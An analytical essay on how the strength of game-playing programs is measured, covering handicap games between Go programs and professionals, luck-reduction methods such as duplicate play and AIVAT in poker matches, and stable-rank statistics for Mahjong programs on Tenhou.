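DeepMind also measured its progress in handicap stones. According to Okun's report from the Ke Jie match for the American Go Association, lead researcher David Silver said in a talk that the Fan version could give four stones to the best earlier programs, the Lee version could give three to the Fan version, and Master was three stones stronger than the Lee version. He cautioned that these stones might not convert directly into human handicaps.

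Professionals at the event suggested that because AlphaGo tended to play slowly when ahead, a copy that received three stones might let its opponent catch up, while a human would try harder to protect the lead. If so, it is easier to give three stones to another AlphaGo than to a person of the same strength.

The rating gap per handicap stone varied between versions of AlphaGo. The Lee version was 595 points above the Fan version, or 198 points per stone. Master was 1,119 points above the Lee version, or 373 per stone. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, a forum thread from the day of the talk, pookpooi noticed the high second figure and suggested that each stone is worth more rating points at higher levels. He calculated that at the KGS rate of 230 points per stone, Master would be at about 4,400 instead of 4,800.

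His explanation is plausible, but self-play probably also contributed. DeepMind used a human match to help set the Lee version's rating but used none for Master's, so any exaggeration of Master's lead went uncorrected.

361points tried to convert the handicap stones into human professional grades by counting three AlphaGo stones as two human ones and three grades as one stone. This put AlphaGo Lee at 10 or 11 dan on a scale that officially stops at 9, Master at 16 dan and the version that beat Ke Jie at 19. On this scale, Ke was closer to the weakest professional than to AlphaGo. The essay calls these figures guesses and says only handicap games against people could settle the question. DeepMind never played any in public.

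### KataGo gives handicaps to professionals

Other programs have since played those handicap games. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) reports that Lee Sedol won one against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019. HanDol, playing White, kept its komi, which cancelled part of Lee's head start. Lee lost the next game.

Most of the later evidence comes from KataGo, which anyone can download. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that after 19 days of training on at most 28 graphics processors, KataGo was as strong as ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero. KataGo also became popular for handicap games because it finds strong moves even when it starts far behind. Its training has continued, so it is now probably much stronger than Master, although the two have never played each other.

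KataGo's developers rate each new network by its results against other networks from the same training run, using games played on volunteers' computers. The ratings help in choosing the best network, but they have the same weakness as AlphaGo's, because they come from games between closely related networks and are not calibrated against human results.

The forum thread *KataGo* reports an experiment in which one copy of the program considered about 8,000 positions per move, while another considered only 35 but received three handicap stones. The weaker copy won 6–4, so three stones roughly made up for a more than 200-fold difference in search. Ten games leave a wide margin of error, though, and a person with three stones would face different difficulties.

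Professionals have had mixed results in handicap games against Go programs. The forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* describes a series of videos in which the professional Yoonyoung played KataGo, mostly with three stones, and lost every game. It also mentions a win by Choi Cheolhan with two stones. Players choose which informal games to publish, so these results can't give a reliable winning percentage.

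The best-documented test was in Seoul in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He had already played AlphaGo as a teenager, and the archive of its online games as Master lists him as its 57th opponent. Against KataGo, Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds per move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report.

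Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected move early on. In the second, he chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. The newspaper valued his two handicap stones at about 17 points, and he won the game by 4½. He won the third game by 11½ points and took the match 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He won with ordinary Go, unlike the programs researchers have trained to exploit KataGo's blind spots.

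A 2–1 score corresponds to a lead of 120 points for Shin with his two stones, but the margin of error is more than 400 points, so the fair handicap could easily be one stone or three. The match still gives some idea of the gap between the best human and a top program, and the gap seems larger on DeepMind's scale. If Master was 1,360 points above Lee Sedol, Lee would have needed about six stones if each was worth 230 points, or nearly four if each was worth 373.

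Several things besides self-play could explain the difference. Shin may be much stronger than Lee was in 2016, as professionals' moves have improved since they began studying with programs. KataGo, like a chess engine giving odds, may also be less effective at setting traps for people than its even games suggest. And if a stone is worth nearly 700 rating points at this level, two stones would make up the whole 1,360 points. Top professionals have not played enough games against KataGo at several handicaps to show which of these explanations are right.

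## How were poker bots shown to beat professionals despite the luck of the cards?

A profit over 60 hands of poker would show almost nothing because of the luck of the cards, whereas AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins at Go were strong evidence that it was better than its opponents. To compare poker programs with professionals, researchers had them play thousands of hands and looked for ways to remove luck from the results.

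The three matches with the most hands were in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a game for two players. Before the deal, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips, or fold and give up the pot. In all three matches, both sides started every hand with chips worth 200 big blinds, so each hand was a new sample of the same game.

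### Win rates and sample sizes

Poker players measure results by win rate, the average number of big blinds won per hundred hands (bb/100), because a player can win most hands and still lose money in a few large pots. Researchers often give it in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), and 10 mbb/g equals 1 bb/100. Professionals consider 5 bb/100 a sizable margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100 to an opponent who always raises, since the forced bets cost one big blind on one hand and half on the next.

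The results of Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program, show how much luck there is. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that it beat four professionals by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands, with a p-value of 0.0002. In a one-sided test, that p-value puts the result 3.54 standard errors above zero, so the standard error was about 41.5 mbb/g, or 0.0415 big blinds per hand. Multiplying by the square root of the number of hands gives the standard deviation of a single hand:

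$$\sigma \approx 0.0415 \times \sqrt{120{,}000} \approx 14.4 \text{ big blinds}$$

(A two-sided test would make it 13.7.) An edge of 5 bb/100 is only 0.05 big blinds per hand, nearly 300 times smaller. For the 95% margin of error to shrink to the size of that edge, the players need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 14.4}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 320{,}000 \text{ hands}$$

If four professionals played for 53 days at the pace of the Libratus match, a player with a true edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would have only a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many hands.

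These figures are also optimistic, because the organisers of the Libratus match had already removed some of the luck. The raw results of the program DeepStack had a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand, which raises the 320,000 hands to about 870,000.

Elo's formula would be awkward to use here because it would give the same two players a different rating gap depending on the length of their match. With a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand, a player with an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands finishes ahead in about 53% of 1,000-hand matches, 58% of 10,000-hand matches and 75% of 100,000-hand matches. The formula would turn those shares into rating gaps of 18, 58 and 186 points.

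The main matches between programs and professionals had these results:

| Year | Program | Game | Professionals | Hands | Program's win rate (bb/100) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Polaris | Two-player limit | 2 | 3,990 | −1.0 | about ±8 |
| 2008 | Polaris | Two-player limit | 7 | about 6,000 | +3.3 | about ±7 |
| 2015 | Claudico | Two-player no-limit | 4 | 80,000 | −9.2 | about ±10 |
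| 2016 | DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | 33 | 44,852 | +48.6 | ±4.0 |
| 2017 | Libratus | Two-player no-limit | 4 | 120,000 | +14.7 | about ±8 |
| 2019 | Pluribus, one copy | Six-player no-limit | 13 | 10,000 | +4.8 | ±4.9 |
| 2019 | Pluribus, five copies | Six-player no-limit | 2 | 10,000 | +3.3 | ±2.9 |

The margins of error for Polaris are estimates based on how much its results varied between sessions. The margin for Claudico assumes its results had the same standard deviation per hand as Libratus's.

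### Playing the same cards from both sides

Duplicate play, borrowed from bridge, removes part of the luck. Two humans play the program in separate matches, and the cards dealt to each human are dealt to the program in the other match. The organisers then add the two results together, so neither side has better cards overall.

The University of Alberta used this method for Polaris, its program for limit hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size. In July 2007 Polaris played the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver, in what the university's *The First Man-Machine* calls a $50,000 match. Of the four duplicate sessions of about 500 hands each, the humans won two, Polaris won one and one was a draw. According to the university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the humans finished $395 ahead in a $10/$20 game, which was not a statistically significant lead. The university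 added that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions overall.

A stronger version of Polaris played seven professionals from the coaching site Stoxpoker in 2008. One of the matches shows how much luck duplicate play can cancel. According to the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*, Mark Newhouse won $251,500 from Polaris, while his partner IJay Palansky lost $307,500 with the opposite cards. Either result alone would have looked decisive, but together they put Polaris $56,000 ahead, or 56 of the $1,000 small bets used in the early betting rounds.

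Polaris won three of the six matches, lost two and drew one, which *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) reports as a victory. The rules counted a match as a draw if the two sides finished within 25 small bets of each other. The results of the ten matches in 2007 and 2008 suggest a standard deviation of about 70 small bets per match, so even two equally strong sides would exceed that margin about seven times in ten. Polaris's total lead was 195 small bets, with a standard error of roughly 170. The 2008 results are therefore good evidence that Polaris could compete with professionals, but weak evidence that it was better than them.

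Duplicate play can't remove all luck, because two players with the same cards often play them differently. One may fold just before a card that would have won the hand, while the other stays in and collects a large pot. The timing of a successful bluff is also partly luck, since good players bluff at random. The method also needs twice as many people, and the organisers have to keep partners apart so they can't tell each other which cards are coming.

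Brown and Sandholm added another correction for Libratus. When the players had bet everything before the last shared card, the organisers averaged the result over all the cards that could still come, instead of letting a single deal decide the pot. Together with duplicate play, this probably explains most of the difference between Libratus's 14.4 big blinds per hand and DeepStack's 24, although the two programs also faced different players.

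### Was Claudico's loss a tie?

By 2015 researchers had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em and turned to the no-limit game. That spring Carnegie Mellon's Claudico played the professionals Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les at a casino in Pittsburgh. Ganzfried (2015), who helped build Claudico, writes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that each professional played 20,000 hands, with Polk and Les as one duplicate pair and Kim and Li as the other. Carnegie Mellon University announced beforehand that Microsoft Research and the casino would put up $100,000. ZME Science's *Computer squares off against professional poker players* reports that the players shared it according to their results, from $44,676 for Li down to $10,000 for Les.

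The four professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.2 bb/100. Carnegie Mellon University called this a "statistical tie". The Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015) reports that Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, insisted towards the end that it was a draw, and that Polk smiled and shook his head in response. Card Player reported the result as a win for the players in *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot*.

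If Claudico's hands varied as much as Libratus's, the standard error was about 5.1 bb/100 and the humans were 1.8 standard errors ahead. Two equal sides would finish at least this far apart in about 7% of such matches. The humans' lead was therefore significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) similarly describes Claudico's loss as "on the very edge of the statistical test".

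Calling the match a "tie" is misleading. The result leaves some doubt about whether the humans were better, but it gives no reason to think the two sides were equal. The best estimate is that the professionals won at nearly twice the rate they consider sizable, and the 95% interval extends to about 19 big blinds per 100 hands in their favour. ZME Science suggested that the lead was small next to the $150 million or more in total bets, but that total mostly reflects the number of hands and the size of the pots.

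The results for individual players are much less certain, because duplicate play helps only when the organisers combine both partners' scores. Li won 529,033 chips, or about 26 big blinds per 100 hands, but the margin of error on one player's raw result over 20,000 hands is roughly 33 big blinds per 100.

### How AIVAT subtracts luck

AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", removes far more luck than duplicate play and needs no human partner. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (*AIVAT*, 2018) designed it for matches where the evaluator knows the program's full strategy, including how often it would take each action with each hand.

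The method starts with an estimate of how much each situation is worth to the program. Whenever something random happens, it adds a correction equal to the average estimated value before the event minus the estimated value after it. If $p(a)$ is the probability of each possible outcome, $u(a)$ is the estimated value after that outcome and $a^*$ is what actually happened, the correction is

$$k = \sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - u(a^*)$$

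A lucky event gives a negative correction, and an unlucky one gives a positive correction.

Suppose one shared card is still to come, and there is a 25% chance that it will help the program. The program's position is worth an estimated 20 big blinds if the card helps and −4 if it doesn't, so its average value before the card is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−4) = 2. If the card helps, AIVAT adds 2 − 20 = −18 to the program's result. If it doesn't, AIVAT adds 2 − (−4) = 6. Over many hands, these corrections average 0.25 × (−18) + 0.75 × 6 = 0.

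AIVAT corrects for the program's own choices in the same way, because the evaluator knows their probabilities too. Suppose that after the good card the program bets 80% of the time, which is worth an estimated 22 big blinds, and checks (passes without betting) 20% of the time, which is worth an estimated 12. The average is 20, so the correction is 20 − 22 = −2 if it bets and 20 − 12 = 8 if it checks. These corrections also average zero. If the good card comes, the program bets and it ends up winning 30 big blinds, its adjusted result is 30 − 18 − 2 = 10. Two of those ten were the value of its position before the card, and the other eight came from what happened after the bet, such as the opponent's decision to call. AIVAT does not correct for the opponent's decisions, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

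The estimates don't have to be accurate for the corrections to average zero. If the evaluator had wrongly valued the good card at 40 instead of 20, the average before the card would be 7, and the corrections would be −33 and 11. Their average is 0.25 × (−33) + 0.75 × 11, which is still zero. Bad estimates make the adjusted results vary more, but they don't favour either side. The human players also can't improve their expected score by changing their style to suit the method.

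AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the program might have held. Suppose the program calls a last bet and wins 30 big blinds, but was equally likely to have reached the same point with a weaker hand that lost 30. AIVAT starts from the average of the two, zero, instead of the 30 the program won. It can do this because the human could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same way in either case.

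In the DeepStack match, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%. A match then needs about 44 times fewer hands (1/0.15²) for the same precision, so showing an edge of 5 bb/100 takes about 20,000 hands instead of 870,000. The reduction depends on how good the value estimates are. With cruder estimates, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 68% in games between programs, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten.

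DeepStack also played 28 tournament-style matches against human players, each lasting until one side had no chips left. It won 14 and lost 14. Based on the raw result, its estimated chance of winning a match was 50%, give or take 20 percentage points. With the AIVAT method, the estimate was 59%, give or take 1.8 points.

### How strong were DeepStack's opponents?

DeepStack, built mainly at the University of Alberta, played 33 professionals from 17 countries in late 2016, recruited with help from the International Federation of Poker. Each agreed to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, but only 11 finished. DeepStack won by 49.2 ± 22.0 big blinds per 100 hands before the luck adjustment and by 48.6 ± 4.0 after it.

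AIVAT made much more difference to the individual results. Martin Sturc won 51.5 ± 57.5 bb/100 from DeepStack in actual chips. After the adjustment, Moravčík and colleagues estimated that he was losing by 7.0 ± 11.9, the best result among those who finished. DeepStack beat the other ten by statistically significant margins. One of them, Laak, had beaten Polaris nine years earlier but lost about 21 bb/100 to DeepStack.

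Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, objected that these opponents did not specialize in the two-player no-limit game. The results support their objection, because specialists would be very unlikely to lose more than they would by folding every hand. Folding every hand would have lost at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands, but four of the professionals who played at least 1,000 hands lost more than 100 after the luck adjustment.

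The incentives were weak too. The organisers offered prizes only to the top three finishers, who would receive 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. They ranked players by AIVAT score, so good cards did little to help anyone win a prize, but a player who was well behind had little reason to concentrate or continue. The match clearly shows that DeepStack was far better than this group as a whole. It does not show that DeepStack could beat the best specialists, since even Sturc's result is compatible with a small human edge.

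### Libratus and the specialists

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 duplicate hands over 20 days against four specialists: Kim and Les, who had both faced Claudico, and Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. The organisers guaranteed each player $20,000 and divided another $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer. Each player therefore had a reason to outperform his teammates, but the team earned $200,000 in total whether it won or lost.

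Brown and Sandholm designed the other conditions to favour the humans. The professionals chose their own schedule and could think as long as they liked. Every evening they received records of all the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded, and spent hours studying them with software and outside helpers. They also worked together to find weaknesses by trying different bet sizes. If a player said he had clicked the wrong button, the organisers cancelled the hand.

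Libratus still won by 14.7 bb/100 and finished ahead of all four players. The 95% interval runs from about 6.6 to 22.8, so this is much stronger evidence than Claudico's match, although the size of the lead remains uncertain. The calculation treats all 120,000 hands as independent samples of the same contest, which is only roughly true because both sides changed their play. The humans adapted, and Libratus, like Deep Blue, was changing during the match. Overnight it computed better responses to up to three of the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

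DeepStack's win rate was more than three times as high as Libratus's, but it faced weaker opponents, so the difference doesn't show that it was the better program. Libratus's match is better evidence of play above the best human level, even though the organisers did not use AIVAT. If AIVAT had worked as well for Libratus as it did for DeepStack, about 11,000 hands would have given the same precision.

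### Pluribus at two kinds of table

Most people play poker at tables of six or more, where a profit is harder to interpret because a player may make money mainly from one weak opponent without being better than the others. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested their six-player program, Pluribus, in two formats that deal with this problem differently.

In one format, a single copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million in their careers. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals used aliases, so they could learn one another's habits without knowing who they were facing. The researchers divided $50,000 among them, paying each player between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand. The rate rose steadily with the player's luck-adjusted results, which encouraged players to maximise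 their expected winnings, as in an ordinary cash game.

Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, after adjustment for luck with a version of AIVAT adapted to six players. Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided 95% interval would run from just below zero to 9.7, so the result is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence of a profit.

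That profit means the humans lost about 1 bb/100 on average, since the players' gains and losses add up to zero. The strongest professional may still have won more than Pluribus did. Brown and Sandholm could not tell, because AIVAT requires a player's strategy and the humans' strategies were unknown.

In the other format, one human played with five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands for $2,000, with another $2,000 for whichever of them did better. This format measures the individual human directly, with no weak human at the table for anyone to profit from. The copies had no information about who was in which seat, so they couldn't collude against the human. The researchers also replayed every hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's place and subtracted its result, which must average zero against five copies of itself, from the human's.

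Brown and Sandholm found that Elias and Ferguson lost an average of 3.3 bb/100, with a standard error of 1.5. Elias lost 4.0, with a standard error of 2.2, and Ferguson lost 2.5, with a standard error of 2.0, so Ferguson's loss could easily be bad luck. The five-copy format compares Pluribus with a particular person more clearly, but only two people played it. Many more professionals played in the single-copy format, which is also a more realistic table, though its result mixes their strengths together.

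### Choosing the estimates after seeing the hands

The claim that Pluribus made a profit against five humans depends on the luck adjustment. In actual chips, it lost 7.0 bb/100, with a standard error of 8.8. After the adjustment, it won 4.8 bb/100. The difference of 11.8 bb/100 is a believable amount of bad luck over 10,000 hands, but a reader has to trust the value estimates behind the adjustment.

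Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed how this trust could be misplaced. They tuned the value estimates on the same 10,000 Pluribus hands they were evaluating, correcting only for the luck of the cards because they did not have Pluribus's strategy. When they tuned the estimates to make the results vary as little as possible, Pluribus and all 13 humans each appeared to be winning more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the estimates separately for each player, they could "prove" that every player was a winner and also that every player was a loser, with extremely small p-values each time.

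The proof that the corrections average zero over all the hands that might have been dealt still holds, provided that the estimates don't depend on which hands came up. Someone who has seen the hands can choose estimates whose corrections add up to almost anything. Kim and Sandholm conclude that researchers should choose the estimates before looking at the results. They know of no published AIVAT result that breaks this rule, and they state that the original Pluribus findings were correct.

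Poor estimates can make the results noisier. One set, trained on different hands from those it adjusted, raised the standard error from 8.8 to 9.9 bb/100. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates lowered it to 7.5. For the same precision, the weighted version needs 43% fewer hands than the unweighted version, but only about 27% fewer than the raw results. The weighting can also introduce a small bias.

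### Bots against bots

Programs can play far more hands against one another than any human would. From 2006 to 2018, research groups and hobbyists entered their programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which used duplicate play to compare them. The differences at the top could be very small. In 2016 the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8, beat its two closest rivals by 1.2 ± 1.0 and 2.4 ± 2.0 bb/100.

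Winning the competition was weak evidence of how well a program would do against people. Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian7 beat every other entrant by a statistically significant margin in 2014. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, describe their next program as based on Tartanian7, and that program lost to Polk's team.

The competition's last winner was Slumbot, by Eric Jackson, who put it online in 2021 so that anyone could test a program against it. Slumbot works out its whole strategy in advance for a simplified version of the game with a limited choice of bet sizes. GTO Wizard AI, made by a company that sells poker training tools, computes its strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands in 2022. That lead is too large to be explained by luck, whether the 4.1 is a standard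 error or a 95% margin.

Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, say the result makes GTO Wizard AI the strongest no-limit hold'em program. The result shows a clear advance on the last competition winner, but GTO Wizard AI has no published match against Libratus, DeepStack or Pluribus, so how it compares with them is unknown.

The company now offers GTO Wizard AI as a public opponent for other programs, including language models, and adjusts the results with AIVAT. Provost and colleagues report that the adjustment reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, while *PokerSkill* (2026), which used the same service, reports a factor of thirty. Calculating a test's margin of error from its own results is safer than relying on either figure.

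### Why win rates don't add up

These win rates can't be added together the way differences in Elo ratings can, because Elo treats strength as a single number. If A beats B by 10 bb/100 and B beats C by 5, A won't necessarily beat C by 15. A poker win rate measures how much one strategy gains from the particular mistakes of another, and a different opponent may exploit different mistakes.

Rock-paper-scissors shows that winning margins can't always be added to predict another result. A player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock by one point a game. The player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who picks among the three at random. The player who always chooses paper also breaks even against the random player, though adding the margins predicts a win of one point a game.

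In poker, too, two players' results against a third may not show how they would do against each other. Moravčík and colleagues point out that Slumbot and another competition program, Act1, were within 2 bb/100 of each other when they played, yet an opponent designed to find their weaknesses could win far more from Slumbot. In an even more extreme case, a player who always folds loses 75 bb/100 to any opponent who always raises, whether that opponent is otherwise an expert or a beginner.

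The Carnegie Mellon programs' results can be used to check whether win rates add up. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6.3 ± 2.8 bb/100 and its four human opponents by 14.7 bb/100. If win rates added up, Baby Tartanian8 would have beaten those professionals by 8.4 bb/100. That match never took place, but less than two years earlier Claudico had lost by 9.2 bb/100 to a team that included two of the same players. Baby Tartanian8 would have needed to be almost 18 bb/100 better than Claudico against people, at a time when the best programs were beating one another by only one or two. The wide margins of error could explain part of the gap, and the human teams were not identical, but it is more likely that much of the gap arose because the professionals found weaknesses in Claudico that other programs had never searched for.

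## How is Mahjong skill measured at a table of four?

A Mahjong player faces three opponents at once, so the result depends partly on how weak they are, as it does at a six-player poker table. In Japanese Mahjong, only the finishing order counts. Four equally good players would each come first, second, third and last 25% of the time. LuckyJ, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, has one of the best records of any player, yet it has come first in only 31.5% of its games and last in 16.7%.

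Each player holds 13 hidden tiles. Players take turns drawing a tile and discarding one until somebody completes a winning hand, usually four sets and a pair, and takes points from one or all of the others. A game normally lasts 8 to 12 of these rounds, and the total scores decide the finishing places. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) point out in *Suphx*, their paper on Microsoft's program, that a player with a big lead may deliberately let a trailing opponent win the last round. Counting rounds won would penalise that good decision, so online servers grade players by finishing place.

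### Rooms and rank points on Tenhou

The best-known ratings of Mahjong programs come from Tenhou, a Japanese server that had more than 350,000 active users when Suphx played there in 2019. Players start as rookies, then advance from 9 kyu to 1 kyu and from 1 dan to 10 dan. The only level above 10 dan is a permanent honorary title, which 13 people had won by the time of the Suphx paper.

Tenhou has four rooms. According to a reply in wavemotion's forum thread *Tenhou Rankings and Advancement* (2012), players needed 4 dan and a separate server rating of 1800 to enter the third, the expert room, and 7 dan and a rating of 2000 to enter the fourth, the phoenix room. Tenhou admits programs to the expert room but keeps the phoenix room for humans.

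According to Dwango Media Village's *Deep Learning Mahjong AI "NAGA"*, a full-length game in the expert room earns 75 rank points for first place, 30 for second and none for third. The player in last place loses 45 points at 1 dan and 15 more at each higher grade, so the loss is 105 points at 5 dan, 150 at 8 dan and 180 at 10 dan. A player promoted to a dan grade starts with 200 points times the grade and needs twice that total to move up. At 8 dan, for example, a player starts with 1,600 points, moves up at 3,200 and drops a grade at zero.

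### Where the points balance

Because the penalty grows with the grade, a player whose results stay the same will eventually reach a grade where gains and losses cancel out. That grade is the stable rank. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$ are the shares of first, second and last places, the average change in points per game at grade $D$ is

$$75\,p_1 + 30\,p_2 - (30 + 15D)\,p_4$$

Setting this to zero and solving for $D$ gives

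$$D = \frac{5p_1 + 2p_2}{p_4} - 2$$

Li and colleagues use the same formula. (Their list of Tenhou's rules gives awards of 50 and 20 points for the expert room, which would not produce it. Those are probably the awards for a shorter form of the game.) Suphx came first in 29.3% of its games, second in 27.5% and last in 18.7%, so its stable rank should be

$$\frac{5 \times 29.3 + 2 \times 27.5}{18.7} - 2 \approx 8.78$$

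The published figure is 8.74, and the difference comes from rounding in the percentages. A player who finishes in each place equally often has a stable rank of exactly 5 dan, so 5 dan represents an average result in the expert room.

Last places have a large effect on stable rank because they are the denominator in its formula. At Suphx's level, one more last place in every hundred games lowers stable rank by at least half a dan. If Suphx had finished last in 19.7% of its games instead of 18.7%, with one percentage point fewer third places, its stable rank would have fallen from 8.78 to 8.23. If the extra last places had replaced first places instead, it would have fallen to 7.97.

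Stable rank also depends on Tenhou's point system. Bakuuchi, an earlier program from the University of Tokyo, had a slightly better average finishing place than Dwango's NAGA (2.40 against 2.43), but NAGA had the higher stable rank (6.64 against 6.59) because it finished last less often. Bakuuchi could have ranked above NAGA under a system that gave more points for first place.

### How many games are enough?

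The standard error of a stable rank after $n$ games is roughly

$$SE = \frac{1}{p_4}\sqrt{\frac{25p_1 + 4p_2 + (D+2)^2 p_4}{n}}$$

The square root measures, in units of 15 points, how much the average rank points vary by chance. Dividing by $p_4$ converts this into dan, because the penalty for finishing last grows by 15 points with each grade.

For results like Suphx's, the standard error after 1,000 games is 0.93 dan, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.8 dan either way. A program with a measured rank of 8.74 could have a true rank from about 6.9 to 10.6. After 5,760 games the margin is 0.76 dan, and cutting it to half a dan would take about 13,000 games. Riichi Notes' *How to Measure Mahjong Luck and Skill* (2024), which simulated many sets of results, found that players need about 400 games for a margin of around 2 dan. The margin is wider for stronger players because they finish last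 less often, so a few more or fewer last places change their measured rank more.

Short trials on the server are therefore nearly useless for comparing strong players. *Building a 3-Player Mahjong AI using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions a 2018 program that reached a Tenhou rating of 1822 after 76 matches. At 5 dan, a stable rank based on 76 matches would have a margin of error of about 4 dan.

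### Suphx's 5,760 games

Suphx learned from records of strong human players and then improved through self-play. Synced (2019) reports that it played 5,760 games in Tenhou's expert room from March to June 2019, reaching 10 dan and a stable rank of 8.74. The version on the server left out a method that adjusted its strategy to each starting hand, because the calculations took too long for Tenhou's time limits.

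Here are its results beside those of the two earlier programs, a group of human players and LuckyJ:

| Player | Games | Highest grade | First | Last | Stable rank | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 9 dan | 28.0% | 22.4% | 6.59 | ±0.25 |
| NAGA (by 2020) | 9,649 | 8 dan | 25.6% | 21.1% | 6.64 | ±0.46 |
| Humans who had reached 10 dan | 8,031 | 10 dan | 28.0% | 20.5% | 7.46 | ±0.55 |
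| Suphx | 5,760 | 10 dan | 29.3% | 18.7% | 8.74 | ±0.76 |
| LuckyJ | 1,145 | 10 dan | 31.5% | 16.7% | 10.68 | about ±2.1 |

The margins come from the formula above. The results come from Li and colleagues, except for LuckyJ's, which Riichi Notes gives.

Suphx led the human group by 1.28 dan, with a margin of error of 0.93. The lead is too large to be explained by chance, but its true size could be anything from about a third of a dan to more than two dan. Suphx's lead of about 2 dan over Bakuuchi and NAGA is even clearer.

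The programs differed more in defence than in attack. Suphx won 22.8% of its rounds, slightly fewer than Bakuuchi, but it discarded an opponent's winning tile in only 10.1% of them, compared with 12.2% for Bakuuchi and 11.4% for NAGA. A player who discards the winning tile loses the hand's full value in points, so avoiding this is one of the best ways to stay out of last place.

### Why 10 dan says less than 8.74

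The highest grade a player has ever reached depends on luck and on how many games they play. At 9 dan, a player loses 165 points for finishing last, and one with Suphx's results would lose about 0.7 points per game on average. Suphx therefore needed better results than its average to get from 9 dan to 10 dan. If its results are treated as a random walk starting at 1,800 points, it had about a 40% chance of reaching the 3,600 needed for 10 dan before dropping to zero. A player who drops to 8 dan can climb back and try again, so the chance of having reached 10 dan at some point grows with the number of games played.

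Bakuuchi reached 9 dan with a stable rank of 6.59, while NAGA reached only 8 dan with almost the same stable rank. Bakuuchi had played three times as many games, so it had more chances for a lucky run.

Luck can keep a player at the wrong grade for a long time. Riichi Notes simulated players whose true level was 5 dan. Within 400 games, those who had risen to 6 dan dropped back only 72% of the time, and those who had fallen to 4 dan climbed back 80% of the time.

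These problems also affect one of the best-known claims about Suphx, that it rated above 99.99% of Tenhou's ranked human players. Li and colleagues based it on the highest grade each active user had reached. It shows that very few people had matched Suphx's best grade, but many of those who hadn't were casual players, and the figure doesn't show how Suphx compared with the best few dozen. Microsoft's *Mastering Mahjong with AI and machine learning* says that 180 people had ever reached 10 dan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these players can differ greatly in strength, which is why they preferred stable rank.

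### Who were the "top humans"?

The best humans mostly played in the phoenix room, where Suphx could not play, so comparing Suphx with them was difficult. Stable ranks from that room can't be compared directly with those from the room Suphx used, because the phoenix room awards more points for first and second place. A player who finishes in every place equally often would have a stable rank of about 7 dan in the phoenix room instead of 5, despite facing stronger opponents.

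Li and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only the games that 10-dan players had played in the expert room after reaching 10 dan. The games just before a promotion tend to include a lucky run, so counting them would have made the humans look too strong.

Few of these people had played enough games there for a rank of their own, so Li and colleagues pooled all 8,031 games as if one person had played them. If about 100 people contributed, they played about 80 games each on average, and an individual stable rank would have a margin of error of more than 5 dan. The pooled rank of 7.46 is an average weighted towards those who played most. It supports the claim that Suphx did better than a typical 10-dan player in that room, but it can't establish the paper's claim that Suphx was better than "most" of them, let alone the strongest.

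The humans may not have been playing their best, either. A 10 dan player with a stable rank of 7.46 loses about 8 rank points per game in the expert room. Players who cared about their grade had good reason to stay in the phoenix room, so some of those who visited the expert room may have been playing casually, in which case 7.46 underestimates their skill.

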